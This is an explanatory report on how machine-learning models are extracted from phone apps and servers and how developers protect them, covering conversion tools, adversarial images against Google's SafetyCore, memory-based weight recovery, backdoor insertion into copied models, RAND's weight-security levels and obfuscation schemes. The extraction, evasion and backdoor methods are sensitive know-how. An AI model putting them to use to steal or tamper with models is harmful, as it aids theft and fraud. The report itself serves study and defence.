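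The file also lacks the optimiser state, the running values used to calculate each change to the weights during training. For a ResNet, this is usually one number per parameter, called momentum, which averages recent changes. A developer may save it in a training checkpoint, but an app doesn't need it. Its loss matters little to a copier, because a restarted optimiser soon builds up new values. At the common setting of 0.9, a training step's influence on the momentum falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 further steps.

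Losing the training code matters more. It includes the learning rate, how the developer varied the images, and the loss function, which measures how wrong each answer is. The copier can often guess the loss function from the network's last step. According to Guyomard and colleagues, a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, suggests that each image has one label. A sigmoid, which gives each score its own value between zero and one, suggests that an image can have several. The other settings cannot be inferred as clearly from the network.

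Class names are often missing too, although Huang and colleagues list labels among the resources developers may package with a model. A copier who cannot identify a class can still use the layers before the output layer.

### Making the copy trainable

Training requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. LiteRT runs models but does not calculate gradients for its ordinary model files. To continue training, a copier therefore has to rebuild the network in a framework such as PyTorch.

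Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool called REOM that does this automatically. They collected 244 LiteRT models from Android apps and first tried existing converters, which translate a model to ONNX and then to PyTorch. Only 16 of the models converted successfully. REOM modifies the ONNX version before the second step, and it converted 226 of the 244, or 92.6%. Some models had more than one problem:

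| Problem | Cases | Solved by REOM |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps around the weights, such as converting integers to decimals | 156 | 156 |
| Operators with no trainable equivalent | 100 | 100 |
| Custom or outdated operators | 24 | 6 |
| Inputs or settings in a different form | 18 | 18 |

REOM removes the extra steps by calculating the converted weights in advance with the quantisation formula above. If an operator has no trainable equivalent, REOM replaces it with several basic operators. For example, quantising a value becomes a division, an addition and a limit on the range.

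REOM tries to replace each custom operator with a standard one that has a similar name. It runs the replacement on 100 random inputs and accepts it if its outputs differ from the original's by no more than 0.1. This method found a match for only 6 of the 24 custom operators. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 100 would have matched all 24, but the converted models might have behaved quite differently from the originals.

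The rebuilt models were close to the originals but not identical. On random inputs, the average difference was mostly below 0.001 of the output range. Zhou and colleagues also compared the accuracy of nine image classifiers before and after rebuilding. The largest gap was for a cassava disease classifier, which dropped from 93.12% to 91.76%. Some of the difference comes from replacing 8-bit calculations with floating-point ones, and some from operators, such as image resizing, that work differently in PyTorch.

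The rebuilt models' gradients were accurate enough to use in attacks on the original models. For one ImageNet classifier, images altered using the rebuilt model's gradients fooled the original 89.03% of the time. Images altered using a similar public model fooled it 10.23% of the time, even though the changes to those images were a hundred times larger.

REOM needs a file it can convert to ONNX, so it does not work directly on compiled programs. Huang and colleagues describe two later tools. TIM also recovers operator settings missing from the file, and REDLC rebuilds trainable models from programs compiled with TVM. Guyomard and colleagues note that TorchScript models need no conversion, and that in 2025 no tool supported ExecuTorch, mainly because the format was new.

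### Continuing from the copy

A copier with a trainable ResNet-50 can adapt it to a new task. To sort images into ten new classes, they could replace the last layer with a new one of 20,490 parameters and keep the other 23.5 million parameters. They would still need labelled images for the new task, but usually far fewer than they would need to train the whole network from scratch.

If the owner folded the batch normalisation, further training will not behave exactly as the original training did. The original training normalised each batch of images using that batch's own mean and variance, whereas a folded network applies the same fixed numbers to every batch. This need not stop the copier. *Table-Based Neural Units* (2019) describes folding the normalisation into a trained network and then continuing to train it without normalisation. A copier could also add new normalisation layers by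 running their own images through the network, measuring each channel's mean and variance, and choosing γ and β so that the new layer initially leaves the channel unchanged.

The copier cannot resume the owner's training run, because that would require the same data and settings. They also cannot be sure how good the copy is. If they test it on public photographs that the owner used for training, its accuracy will probably look too high.

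A thief would also struggle to build an equally good successor, because a network's accuracy depends partly on its training recipe. PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, and the set trained with the better recipe is more accurate. Someone who copied only that file would have the more accurate network but not the recipe for training another.

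## How often have models been taken from real apps?

Researchers have copied thousands of models from published phone apps, mostly by downloading and unpacking the apps. The share with no protection ranged from a quarter to three quarters, depending on the app store and on whether the researchers counted apps or models. Most of these counts date from 2020 to 2023. They measure what researchers could take on their own phones, not how often models are stolen.

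### Unprotected models in Android apps

The usual baseline is *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. A program searched each app for machine-learning libraries and for files that looked like models, and found both in 1,468 apps, about 3%. The models were unencrypted in 602 of these apps (41%) and encrypted in the other 866. In tests, the program missed 30 of 219 known machine-learning apps, and 3 of 100 apps that it flagged contained no machine learning.

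The 41% combines stores with very different rates, and 88% of the apps came from China. According to the conference slides of Sun and colleagues, only 47 of the 178 apps from Google Play encrypted their models. The other 74% did not, compared with about a third of apps on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. The researchers suggest that Chinese developers were more aware of the risk or faced more of it. Encryption also varied by supplier. Among apps with models from SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, 79% had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of apps that used Google's TensorFlow.

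Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same program on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023. It found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Overall, 48.81% of the models were unprotected. Counting each distinct model once lowers the share to 33.83%, so models that recur in many apps were protected less often than the rest. Many of these may be free public models, which nobody has a reason to encrypt. The unprotected share rose over the four years, even though developers had more ways to protect a model.

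A third count comes from Ren, Zuo and colleagues, in *DeMistify*, who examined 1,511 popular Google Play apps from September 2021. They separated encrypted models from those in a custom format, which standard tools cannot open. The results look quite different by app and by model:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps, three stores | 41% |
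| Sun and colleagues | 178 apps, Google Play only | 74% |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 models | 65% |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 apps | 27% |
| Ren and colleagues | 15,435 models | 61% |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 3,000 different models | 34% |

The 65% comes from the study's counts, 4,254 of 6,522, although the paper prints 77%. The 27% is low because Ren and colleagues treated a custom format as protection, and 68% of their apps used one. Sun and colleagues tested only for encryption. Of Ren and colleagues' 1,511 apps, 85 had encrypted models, so by Sun and colleagues' test about 94% would have been unprotected. A custom format slows down someone copying a model, but it has no key, and anyone who works out the format once can read every model stored in it.

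Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. This rate isn't comparable with those from earlier collections, because the team looked only for TensorFlow and LiteRT models and kept only those that loaded correctly.

### Attempts on encrypted models

Since an app has to decrypt its model before using it, Sun and colleagues looked for decrypted copies in the phone's memory. They tried this on 82 apps, spending at most two hours on each. In 53 of them they never got the model to run, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the other 29.

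The paper reports this as 66%, though 18 out of 29 is 62%. Neither figure applies to encrypted apps in general. The success rate across all 82 attempts was 22%. A local customer with a bank account would probably have succeeded more often, but nobody knows whether it would have been as easy to extract models from the apps that never ran as from the others.

One loan app encrypted each of its models, then encrypted the archive that held them, but the researchers still recovered the models. Of the 15 apps that the paper lists individually, eight had more than 10 million downloads. Their models tracked faces, read identity cards and detected malware, among other things, and about half came from commercial suppliers.

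The 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps, because many developers had bought the same encrypted file from the same supplier. That is 40% of the 866 apps with encrypted models (the paper prints 43%). Sun and colleagues deliberately chose widely shared models from the Chinese stores, so 18 models picked at random would have appeared in fewer apps. Another 602 apps had unprotected models, so 949 of the 1,468 apps (65%) contained a model that was either unencrypted or identical to one the researchers had recovered.

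Nayan and colleagues later tried the same extraction tool on ten encrypted models and recovered none that was both complete and useful. They met the same obstacles with registration and bank accounts, and could not monitor some apps. The tool also had trouble locating where a model began and ended in memory. Ten attempts are too few to show that protection had improved, because if each had a 22% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 8% of the time.

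Nayan and colleagues expect such tools to struggle more as developers adopt new machine-learning libraries, since each library arranges a model in memory differently. In a July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues still describe stealing on-device models as "far from trivial" because some developers use custom encryption and custom software for running the model.

### Using a model without copying it

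DeMistify, a tool by Ren and colleagues, avoids having to decrypt the model by using it inside the app. It finds the functions through which the app sends data to its model, runs the app on the researcher's phone, and calls those functions with the researcher's own pictures. The app itself passes the licence check and decrypts the model, so the researcher doesn't need to see the weights.

This worked for 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 83%. However, Ren and colleagues had first found 2,207 apps that seemed to use machine learning, out of 427,471 free apps, and then removed those that crashed, had garbled code or offered no recognisable service. An attacker would have failed on some of the removed apps too. If all of them counted as failures, the success rate would be 57%.

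| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps whose models could be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |

The last column adds up to 1,252, two more than the published total. Apps with custom formats were the easiest to reuse, which makes sense because the method never opens the model file and depends only on finding and calling the right functions.

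Someone who reuses a model in this way has roughly the same access as a customer of an online service, but without fees or query limits. They cannot retrain the model or move it into another program, though they could run the app on a server and sell the model's outputs. They can also train a substitute on those outputs. Ren and colleagues did this with a Google face-analysis model inside an app with more than 100,000 installs, then used the substitutes to prepare altered images. These images fooled the original model 11% of the time when the substitutes were trained on outputs for 3,000 portraits, and 42% of the time with 24,000 portraits.

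### The same models on iPhones

iPhone app files are harder to obtain than Android ones, and for several years researchers studied only Android. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. The models averaged 0.45 megabytes, less than a two-hundredth of the size of ResNet-50, and about 83% were convolutional networks.

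The most common format was Apple's Core ML, with 638 models. Hu and colleagues treated Core ML weights as hidden from outsiders, although Fritz AI had already located them in Apple's compiled files. Hu and colleagues also compared the iPhone apps with their Android counterparts and found 332 models in both. For 62 of these, the iPhone app used Core ML while the Android app contained the same network as a readable LiteRT file, so someone copying one of these models may not need the iPhone version.

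When Hu and colleagues could not compare the weights directly, they fed both versions the same inputs and required identical outputs, which are good evidence of a match but not proof. The 62 are about a tenth of the Core ML models. The share among all iPhone apps is probably lower, because the researchers picked some of the apps for having an Android version that contained a model.

They also used the Android apps to prepare altered images for ten Core ML models. The images fooled all ten, with an average success rate of 75%. Protecting a model on one platform therefore achieves very little if the developer ships it unprotected on the other. Some developers protected the Android version instead. In a sample of 226 iPhone models, 24 had an obfuscated or encrypted counterpart on Android.

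### SafetyCore

In November 2024 Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that checks images for nudity on the phone, so private pictures do not have to leave it. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and show a warning. Guyomard and colleagues studied SafetyCore's model in 2025. They work for Skyld AI, a French firm that sells protection for AI models, so they had a commercial interest in finding one unprotected.

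The researchers found the model, an ordinary, readable LiteRT file, among the files that the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6 phone. Like ResNet-50, the model took a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and had shortcut connections, but it had only four outputs. These used a sigmoid, a sign that one image could belong to several categories. When the researchers fed it explicit images, some outputs rose above 0.5, while all four stayed below 0.5 for harmless images.

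Guyomard and colleagues converted the model to PyTorch and calculated small pixel changes that would alter its output. They sent three harmless pictures altered this way to an Android phone, and Google Messages blurred all three. They report that the same method can make an explicit image pass as harmless, but they give no example, for ethical reasons. Because every Android phone uses the same model, an image misclassified on one phone should be misclassified on the others until Google replaces the model.

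They had less success learning about the training data. They tried to reconstruct a typical training image for each category but failed, probably because the images within a category varied too much.

Some years earlier, Sun and colleagues had warned 12 companies, including Google, about exposed models. Five replied. Two of those had not known about the exposure or its effects, and two knew but had no practical way to prevent it. The SafetyCore paper does not say why Google left this file readable. Google may have decided that encryption would only have delayed the researchers. Guyomard and colleagues argue that someone with full control of a phone can usually capture an encrypted model as the app loads it.

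### What a copied model is worth

Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save about $772,000 in development costs. Their example is a face-recognition model trained on 750,000 images:

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Labelling the images | $9,000 |
| Five engineers for a year | $725,000 |
| Storage and one rented graphics processor for a year | $38,040 |

Almost all of the cost is salaries, so the total depends mainly on how many people the owner needed and for how long. Sun and colleagues took their salary figure from large AI companies and describe the estimate as subjective. Licence fees are a more reliable guide to what a buyer would pay. Face++, another supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline on any number of devices.

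Many models in apps are worth less than this because they closely resemble free ones. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the models in commercial apps were structurally comparable to public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model library. To measure structural similarity, they list the layers of both models and find the longest series of layers that match in name, shape and number type and occur in the same order. If L layers match and the models have L₁ and L₂ layers, the similarity is

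2L / (L₁ + L₂)

They count two models as similar at 80% or above. Suppose a developer takes a public ResNet-50 and replaces its last layer to recognise ten new classes. If we count only the convolutions and the last layer, 53 of 54 layers still match, so the similarity is 98%. If the developer trained only the new layer, the rest of the network is public. The similarity is also 98% if the developer retrained every layer on private photographs, although all the weights may then be new. The 60% therefore shows that app developers seldom have a secret architecture, but not how many have valuable weights.

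A related public model can also help an attacker fool an app's model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public model an app's model was based on and used it to prepare altered images. The attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. Zhou and colleagues compared a rebuilt copy of a model with a similar public one and found that the copy can be far more useful to an attacker. Leaving a fine-tuned model readable can therefore weaken an app's security even if the model cost little to make.

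Model theft is most serious when the model controls access to something. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph. One liveness detection model appeared in 81 apps. More than 100 apps used on-device models for banking or loans. Sun and colleagues warn, though they did not test this, that a criminal with a copy of a model could learn to pass the face check and borrow money in someone else's name.

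A thief could also alter the model and put it back. Wei and colleagues rebuilt extracted models in a trainable form and trained them to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a signal invisible to people. The models behaved normally on other images. Their example is a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone. To cause harm, though, the attacker would have to get the altered model onto the victim's device, which is much harder than copying the original. Huang and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for altered images, since the attacker does not normally control what other people's phones take as input.

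Copying a model for profit needs no access to anyone else's device, and it has attracted the most work on defences. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned the theft of intellectual property, but half of the defences addressed it. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned attacks with altered images, which none of the defences addressed.

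### Signs of actual theft

These success rates don't measure how many models people have stolen. A thief can download an app like any other customer and unpack it, and the owner has no way to notice. A supplier who sells licences may not know either, because with an offline licence like the one from Face++, the supplier cannot count the devices that run its model and so cannot tell an unpaid copy from a paid one.

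Shared licences are the closest these studies come to evidence of theft. A developer who buys a model usually ships the licence file inside the app, and Sun and colleagues found that many of these files were unprotected. In 60 cases, apps from different companies contained the same licence. Twelve companies shared one licence. Sun and colleagues consider illegal use likely, but they did not confirm it with the suppliers, and some of the companies may have belonged to the same group or hired the same contractor. If each of the 60 cases involved one unpaid offline licence at Face++'s prices, the suppliers were losing between $3 million and $12 million a year.

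## Does encrypting the file stop extraction?

Encrypting a model file protects it from people who have only the file, but not from someone who controls the machine that runs the model, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to run it. Encryption is therefore much more useful on a company's own servers than on a customer's phone.

### What an encrypted file still shows

With encryption at rest, a file stays encrypted on the disk, and a program decrypts it only when it needs the contents. The usual method, AES, scrambles the data with a secret key of 128 or 256 bits. Without the key, the names, shapes and weights in a ResNet-50 checkpoint look like random bytes. Guessing the key is impractical, because trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

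Encryption normally leaves a file's length almost unchanged, so someone might guess that a 102-megabyte encrypted file contains a ResNet-50. They would gain very little, because the weights remain unreadable.

After encrypting the file, the owner has to protect a key of 16 or 32 bytes instead of a 102-megabyte file. A company can keep the key on a separate, well-guarded system. But an app needs the key every time it decrypts the model. If the developer puts the key inside the app, anyone who unpacks the app has both the key and the model.

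### Why the weights have to appear in memory

Encryption replaces the four bytes of each weight with four unrelated ones, so a convolution that used them would produce a meaningless result. Some encryption schemes allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they are too slow for ordinary apps. An app therefore decrypts the weights into memory before it runs the model, and usually keeps them there for as long as it needs them.

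A developer could instead decrypt one layer at a time and erase it after use, so fewer readable weights are in memory at any moment. But a ResNet-50 uses every layer for every image, so all its weights pass through memory during a single prediction, and someone who can read the memory throughout that prediction can collect them. The app also has to repeat the decryption for every image, which slows it down.

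### Rebuilding a model from a copy of memory

In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) rebuilt working models from copies of a computer's memory, using a method they designed for investigators. In their example, a self-driving car that keeps training its sign-recognition network on the road misreads a sign and crashes. To find out whether someone tampered with the network by adding altered images to its training data, investigators need the network as it was in that car. The manufacturer's original file lacks the later changes, and any stored copy may be encrypted or on a server in another country.

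Encrypting the stored file does not stop this method, which never opens the file and instead uses copies of the main memory and the graphics processor's memory. The graphics processor's memory often holds the weights, but only as runs of numbers with no markers between arrays. The main memory contains PyTorch's or TensorFlow's records of the model, including its layers and the shapes and locations of its arrays. With these records, the method can divide the numbers into arrays, discard leftovers from earlier computations, and load the weights into an empty model with the same layers.

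Oygenblik and colleagues tested five network designs, including ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They ran each one in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, which gave 30 models. The method recovered every weight of all 30, and each copy had exactly the same test accuracy as its original. For ResNet-152, this took 8 to 11 minutes with PyTorch and about 2.7 to 5.9 hours with TensorFlow, whose records are harder to trace from one to the next. The method also worked on two networks that were still training. The researchers copied the memory ten times at five-minute intervals, and each recovered network performed the same as the running one had when they copied the memory.

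Having the weights made the investigation far more effective. The researchers planted hidden triggers in 24 networks, so that a small mark on a sign could make the network misread it. A test that used the recovered weights identified the affected class in all 24 networks, in about an hour and a half each. A test that used only the networks' outputs took roughly two days each and found none of the triggers.

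The perfect recovery rate depended on favourable conditions. The researchers controlled the computers, used common software that made no attempt to hide the model, and had complete copies of both memories. Extracting models from phone apps is harder. Sun and colleagues succeeded with only 18 of the 82 protected apps they tried. Someone would have to work out how another framework organises its records before the method could support it. A trusted execution environment can also prevent an investigator or a thief from copying the memory.

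### Encryption on a customer's phone

Apple has offered encryption for Core ML models since 2020. Its developer talk *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) describes how it works. Apple's server generates a key for the model, keeps it, and sends a copy to the developer. The developer's build tools encrypt the compiled model, so customers download only the encrypted version. When the app first loads the model, the phone fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely. Core ML then decrypts the model in memory, while the file on the phone remains encrypted.

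Apple's current documentation, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, still describes encrypting the model when the developer builds the app. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Core ML RIP?*, an Apple engineer confirmed that the company still supports Core ML, though it now recommends a newer framework, Core AI, for generative models.

In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) describes trying to get around the encryption. Pastuszak could not obtain the key, because Apple handles the key and the decryption with heavily obfuscated software. But by taking control of the running app, Pastuszak could send the model any input and read its predictions. DeMistify gives the same kind of access on Android. Pastuszak does not describe trying to read the decrypted weights from memory, so the article is evidence that the key is well protected but is little evidence of how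 well the weights are.

Apple's restrictions normally prevent an iPhone's owner from inspecting an app's memory. This gives encrypted models more protection than they would have on an ordinary computer. However, a thief who gets around the restrictions on just one phone can defeat that protection.

Developers who depend on Apple for the key also risk losing access to it. In July 2025, two developers reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a thread on Apple's forum, that their apps could no longer fetch their keys. One said the problem had disappeared by the next day and suspected an outage at Apple. A phone is supposed to fetch each key only once, so an outage should affect only new installations, but this developer reported errors for all of the app's users.

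### Separate keys and remote loading

When a developer builds an encrypted Core ML model into an app, every customer receives the same encrypted file, and the same key opens every copy. Another app might instead use a different key for each device. A key taken from one phone would then not work on another, and the developer could withhold keys from customers who had not paid. But every copy would still contain the same weights, so someone who recovered them from one phone would have the whole model and no longer need a key.

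With remote loading, the app instead downloads the model straight into memory each time it needs it. Guyomard and colleagues point out that this leaves no file on the phone for an attacker to find. The developer's server can also count downloads and refuse suspicious devices. However, like encryption, remote loading does not stop someone with full control of the phone.

Remote loading also slows the app and requires a network connection. At 50 megabits per second, downloading a ResNet-50 takes about 16 seconds. Apple used to offer a service for delivering models separately from apps, but the service saved them on the phone, so it did not provide this protection. Apple's *MLModelCollection* lists the service only for iOS 14.0 to 17.4.

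Keeping decrypted weights off the disk can slow down the model. In a forum post, *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a developer describes downloading an encrypted Core ML model and decrypting it directly into memory. The predictions were correct, but each one took much longer than with a normally compiled model. The developer could restore the speed only by writing the decrypted model to temporary files, compiling it and then deleting the files. This would briefly leave the readable weights on the disk, where someone could copy them.

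### Protecting checkpoints on a company's servers

A company's server also holds decrypted weights in memory while it runs a model. But a thief has to break into the server or already have access through their job to reach them, so the company can add defences that the thief cannot simply switch off.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, gives the most detailed account of these defences. It defines five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

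| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption, access only for relevant staff, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 256-bit encryption, a key management system, no copies on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person |
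| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, no backup route to a lost key |

RAND wrote these levels for the most advanced models, but the first two are mostly standard good practice and would also suit a company with a private ResNet.

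**Keys.** Many storage systems automatically decrypt a file for any account that has permission to read it, so encryption does not help if someone sets the permissions wrongly. At SL2, people must also prove their identity to get the decryption key, so a wrong setting would expose only unreadable bytes. RAND's examples of such mistakes include a 2023 case in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

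**Access.** SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. An employee who manages a server might be able to copy its memory, much as Oygenblik and colleagues did. At SL3, staff can therefore reach the weights only through software that limits what they can do with them. Most people who work with a model need to run or adjust it, and few need to read the whole file. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

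Logs can help the company notice a theft, though they cannot prevent one. From SL2 up, the company must store logs where nobody can edit old entries, so that a thief cannot erase the evidence. It must also keep track of every copy of the model, because a thief can take a forgotten checkpoint from a poorly protected server, however well the other copies are protected.

**Confidential computing** uses a trusted execution environment on the server to keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the hardware. Of these measures, it most directly addresses the problem of readable weights in memory. The experts overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use.

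Experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that anything would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

AI companies do not publish which level they have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that is right, most of them did not yet have reliable protection against their own employees.

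### When a model is too big to steal quickly

A thief who breaks into a server still has to get the weights out. RAND estimates that the most advanced language models take up terabytes. Even a one-terabyte model is almost 10,000 times the size of a ResNet-50, so a limit on outgoing data affects the two very differently:

| Limit on outgoing data | ResNet-50 (102 megabytes) | Language model (1 terabyte) |
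|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 1.7 minutes | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 2.8 hours | 3.2 years |

The limit has to leave room for answers to customers. Suppose a service sends a billion answers a day, each 2,000 bytes long, from 10,000 servers. That is two terabytes a day, so a limit of that size on the whole service would let a thief send out the language model in half a day. But each server sends only 200 megabytes a day. With that limit on each server, a thief who controlled one of them would need almost 14 years to send out the language model, and about 12 hours to send out the ResNet-50.

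Someone who controlled 100 of the servers could cut the 14 years to 50 days. Quantising the 16-bit weights to 4 bits before sending them would make the file about a quarter of the size and cut the time to about 13 days, though the model would lose some accuracy. A limit on outgoing data therefore mainly gives the company time to notice the theft, and it works best alongside good monitoring.

RAND's experts argued about these limits more heatedly than about most other measures. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves. SL4 requires the company to enforce the limits in hardware, because an intruder who controls a server may be able to change a limit set in software. SL3 also limits the number of queries from each account, which makes it harder to copy a model through its answers.

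Limits on outgoing data do little to protect the architecture, because an engineer can describe it in a short message or remember it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to designs and training methods, and identifies 44 ways such ideas can leak. A company can gather its weights on a few secure servers, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. These ideas can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

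A company's server defences also cannot protect copies that it has given to others. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had been giving its weights to researchers on request, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's servers.

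## Can a model be rewritten so that its file is useless to a copier?

A developer can rewrite a model so that someone who only reads the file learns almost nothing from it, usually with little loss of speed. The protection is much weaker against someone who runs the model and records its calculations, because the rewritten model must still give the same answers as the original. Some methods therefore make the model depend on a secret that is not in the file to give accurate answers, but the app also needs that secret to run the model properly.

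The group that built REOM, the tool that makes copied LiteRT models trainable, also built three tools for obfuscating phone models. The group tested each on ten or eleven networks, none of them a ResNet. The published ResNet results come from two other tools, MMGuard and NNSplitter, which depend on a secret.

### Taking the weights out of the model file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, describe a tool that rewrites both a LiteRT file and the engine that reads it. The tool makes five changes:

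| Change | What a reader of the file finds |
|---|---|
| Renaming | A random name such as "Tozwyu" in place of "Conv2D", different for every layer |
| Parameter encapsulation | No weights, because they are now in the engine's compiled code |
| False shapes | Wrong output sizes, for example the same size for every layer |
| False shortcuts | Connections that the engine ignores |
| False layers | Layers that have no effect on the result |

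The developer ships the modified engine with the app. It contains separate code for each renamed layer, so the model still runs correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tried the tool on ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier taken from Android apps. Three public conversion tools could each translate at least nine of the original models into another format, but none could translate any of the obfuscated models. On 1,000 random inputs, the obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals. With 20 false shortcuts and 20 false layers, they took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. With 30 of each, the model and engine together grew by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes, mainly because of the extra code for renamed layers.

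False layers disguise a small network better than a large one. With 30 false shortcuts and 30 false layers added, networks had an average structural similarity of 0.67 to their originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. MiDaS, a large network that estimates distances in photographs, still had a similarity of 0.92.

### How observation at run time defeated ModelObfuscator

A year later, the same group defeated its own tool with DLModelExplorer, a program that monitors an obfuscated model as it runs (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *DynaMO*). The engine uses each layer's random name to find that layer's code, so an observer can use the name to find the code too. Because LiteRT is open source, an attacker can recognise the step where the code puts the weights into memory, and DLModelExplorer records them at that step.

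DLModelExplorer finds the false layers by replacing one layer at a time with a step that copies its input to its output. If the model's answer stays the same, the layer was false. Among the remaining layers, the program then identifies convolutions and similar operators from the sizes of their inputs, weights and outputs. For operators without weights, it tries known operators until one reproduces the recorded output.

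On the same ten models, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights. It correctly sorted 99.89% of layers into real and false ones and named 98.39% of the operators. Each model took 5 to 20 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues left false shapes and false shortcuts out of this test because they considered them even weaker. LiteRT can report the real shapes while the model runs, and an attacker can delete a suspected shortcut and check whether the model still works. The researchers also criticise a method in MindSpore, another framework, that changes the computation and needs extra input values to correct it. The app has to supply those values, so an attacker can find them by unpacking the app.

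### Scrambled weights whose errors cancel

DynaMO, the group's replacement defence, changes the weights that the engine uses. It multiplies one layer's weights by a number *a* and builds the compensating division by *a* into the weights of a later layer. A simpler version would divide the first layer's output by *a* in a separate step, but an observer would notice that step and could read *a* from it.

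Suppose a network has two units in its first layer, then a ReLU, then one output. With *a* = 0.5 and the input (2, 1), the calculation becomes:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | Weights 3 and −1, constant 1 | Weights 1.5 and −0.5, constant 0.5 |
| Second unit | Weights 1 and 2, constant −2 | Weights 0.5 and 1, constant −1 |
| Values after ReLU | 6 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Output layer | Weights 2 and 5, constant 3 | Weights 4 and 10, constant 3 |
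| Output | 2 × 6 + 5 × 2 + 3 = **25** | 4 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 3 = **25** |

All six weights have changed, and so have the values between the layers, but the output is the same. This works for every input. If W₁ and b₁ are the first layer's weights and constants, and W₂ and b₂ are those of the second, then for any positive *a*

ReLU(*a*W₁x + *a*b₁) = *a* · ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

(W₂ / *a*) · *a*h + b₂ = W₂h + b₂

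where h stands for the original values after the ReLU. It is the same kind of rescaling that lets two networks with different weights give identical answers.

Many phone models use a ReLU that also caps values at 6, which complicates the rescaling. This ReLU would normally turn values of 4 and 10 into 4 and 6. If DynaMO first halves them to 2 and 5, the cap has no effect, and doubling them afterwards gives 4 and 10. DynaMO then applies the cap again to get the correct 4 and 6. If it had doubled the values first, the cap would have reduced both to 6, and halving them would have given 3 for both, so the scaling factor *a* has to be less than one.

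DynaMO chooses pairs of layers at random and can scale the same layer several times. It also inserts extra layers that only multiply by a constant. Unlike ModelObfuscator's false layers, these affect the model's output, so replacing one with a layer that just copies its input no longer exposes it.

DLModelExplorer recovered 52.52% of the weights from models protected in this way, instead of 98.76%. The protected models used 28.1% more memory than unprotected ones. Most of the increase comes from ModelObfuscator's changes, which DynaMO applies first. DynaMO itself adds about 3%. On a phone, the protected models ran about 1% slower.

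The drop to 52.52% does not show that a copier would fail, because Zhou and colleagues counted weights as recovered only if they were within 0.0001 of the originals. In the example above, a copier who extracted 1.5, −0.5 and the other rewritten numbers would score zero, even though their copy would also give 25. The published tests do not include running the extracted networks to see whether they still work.

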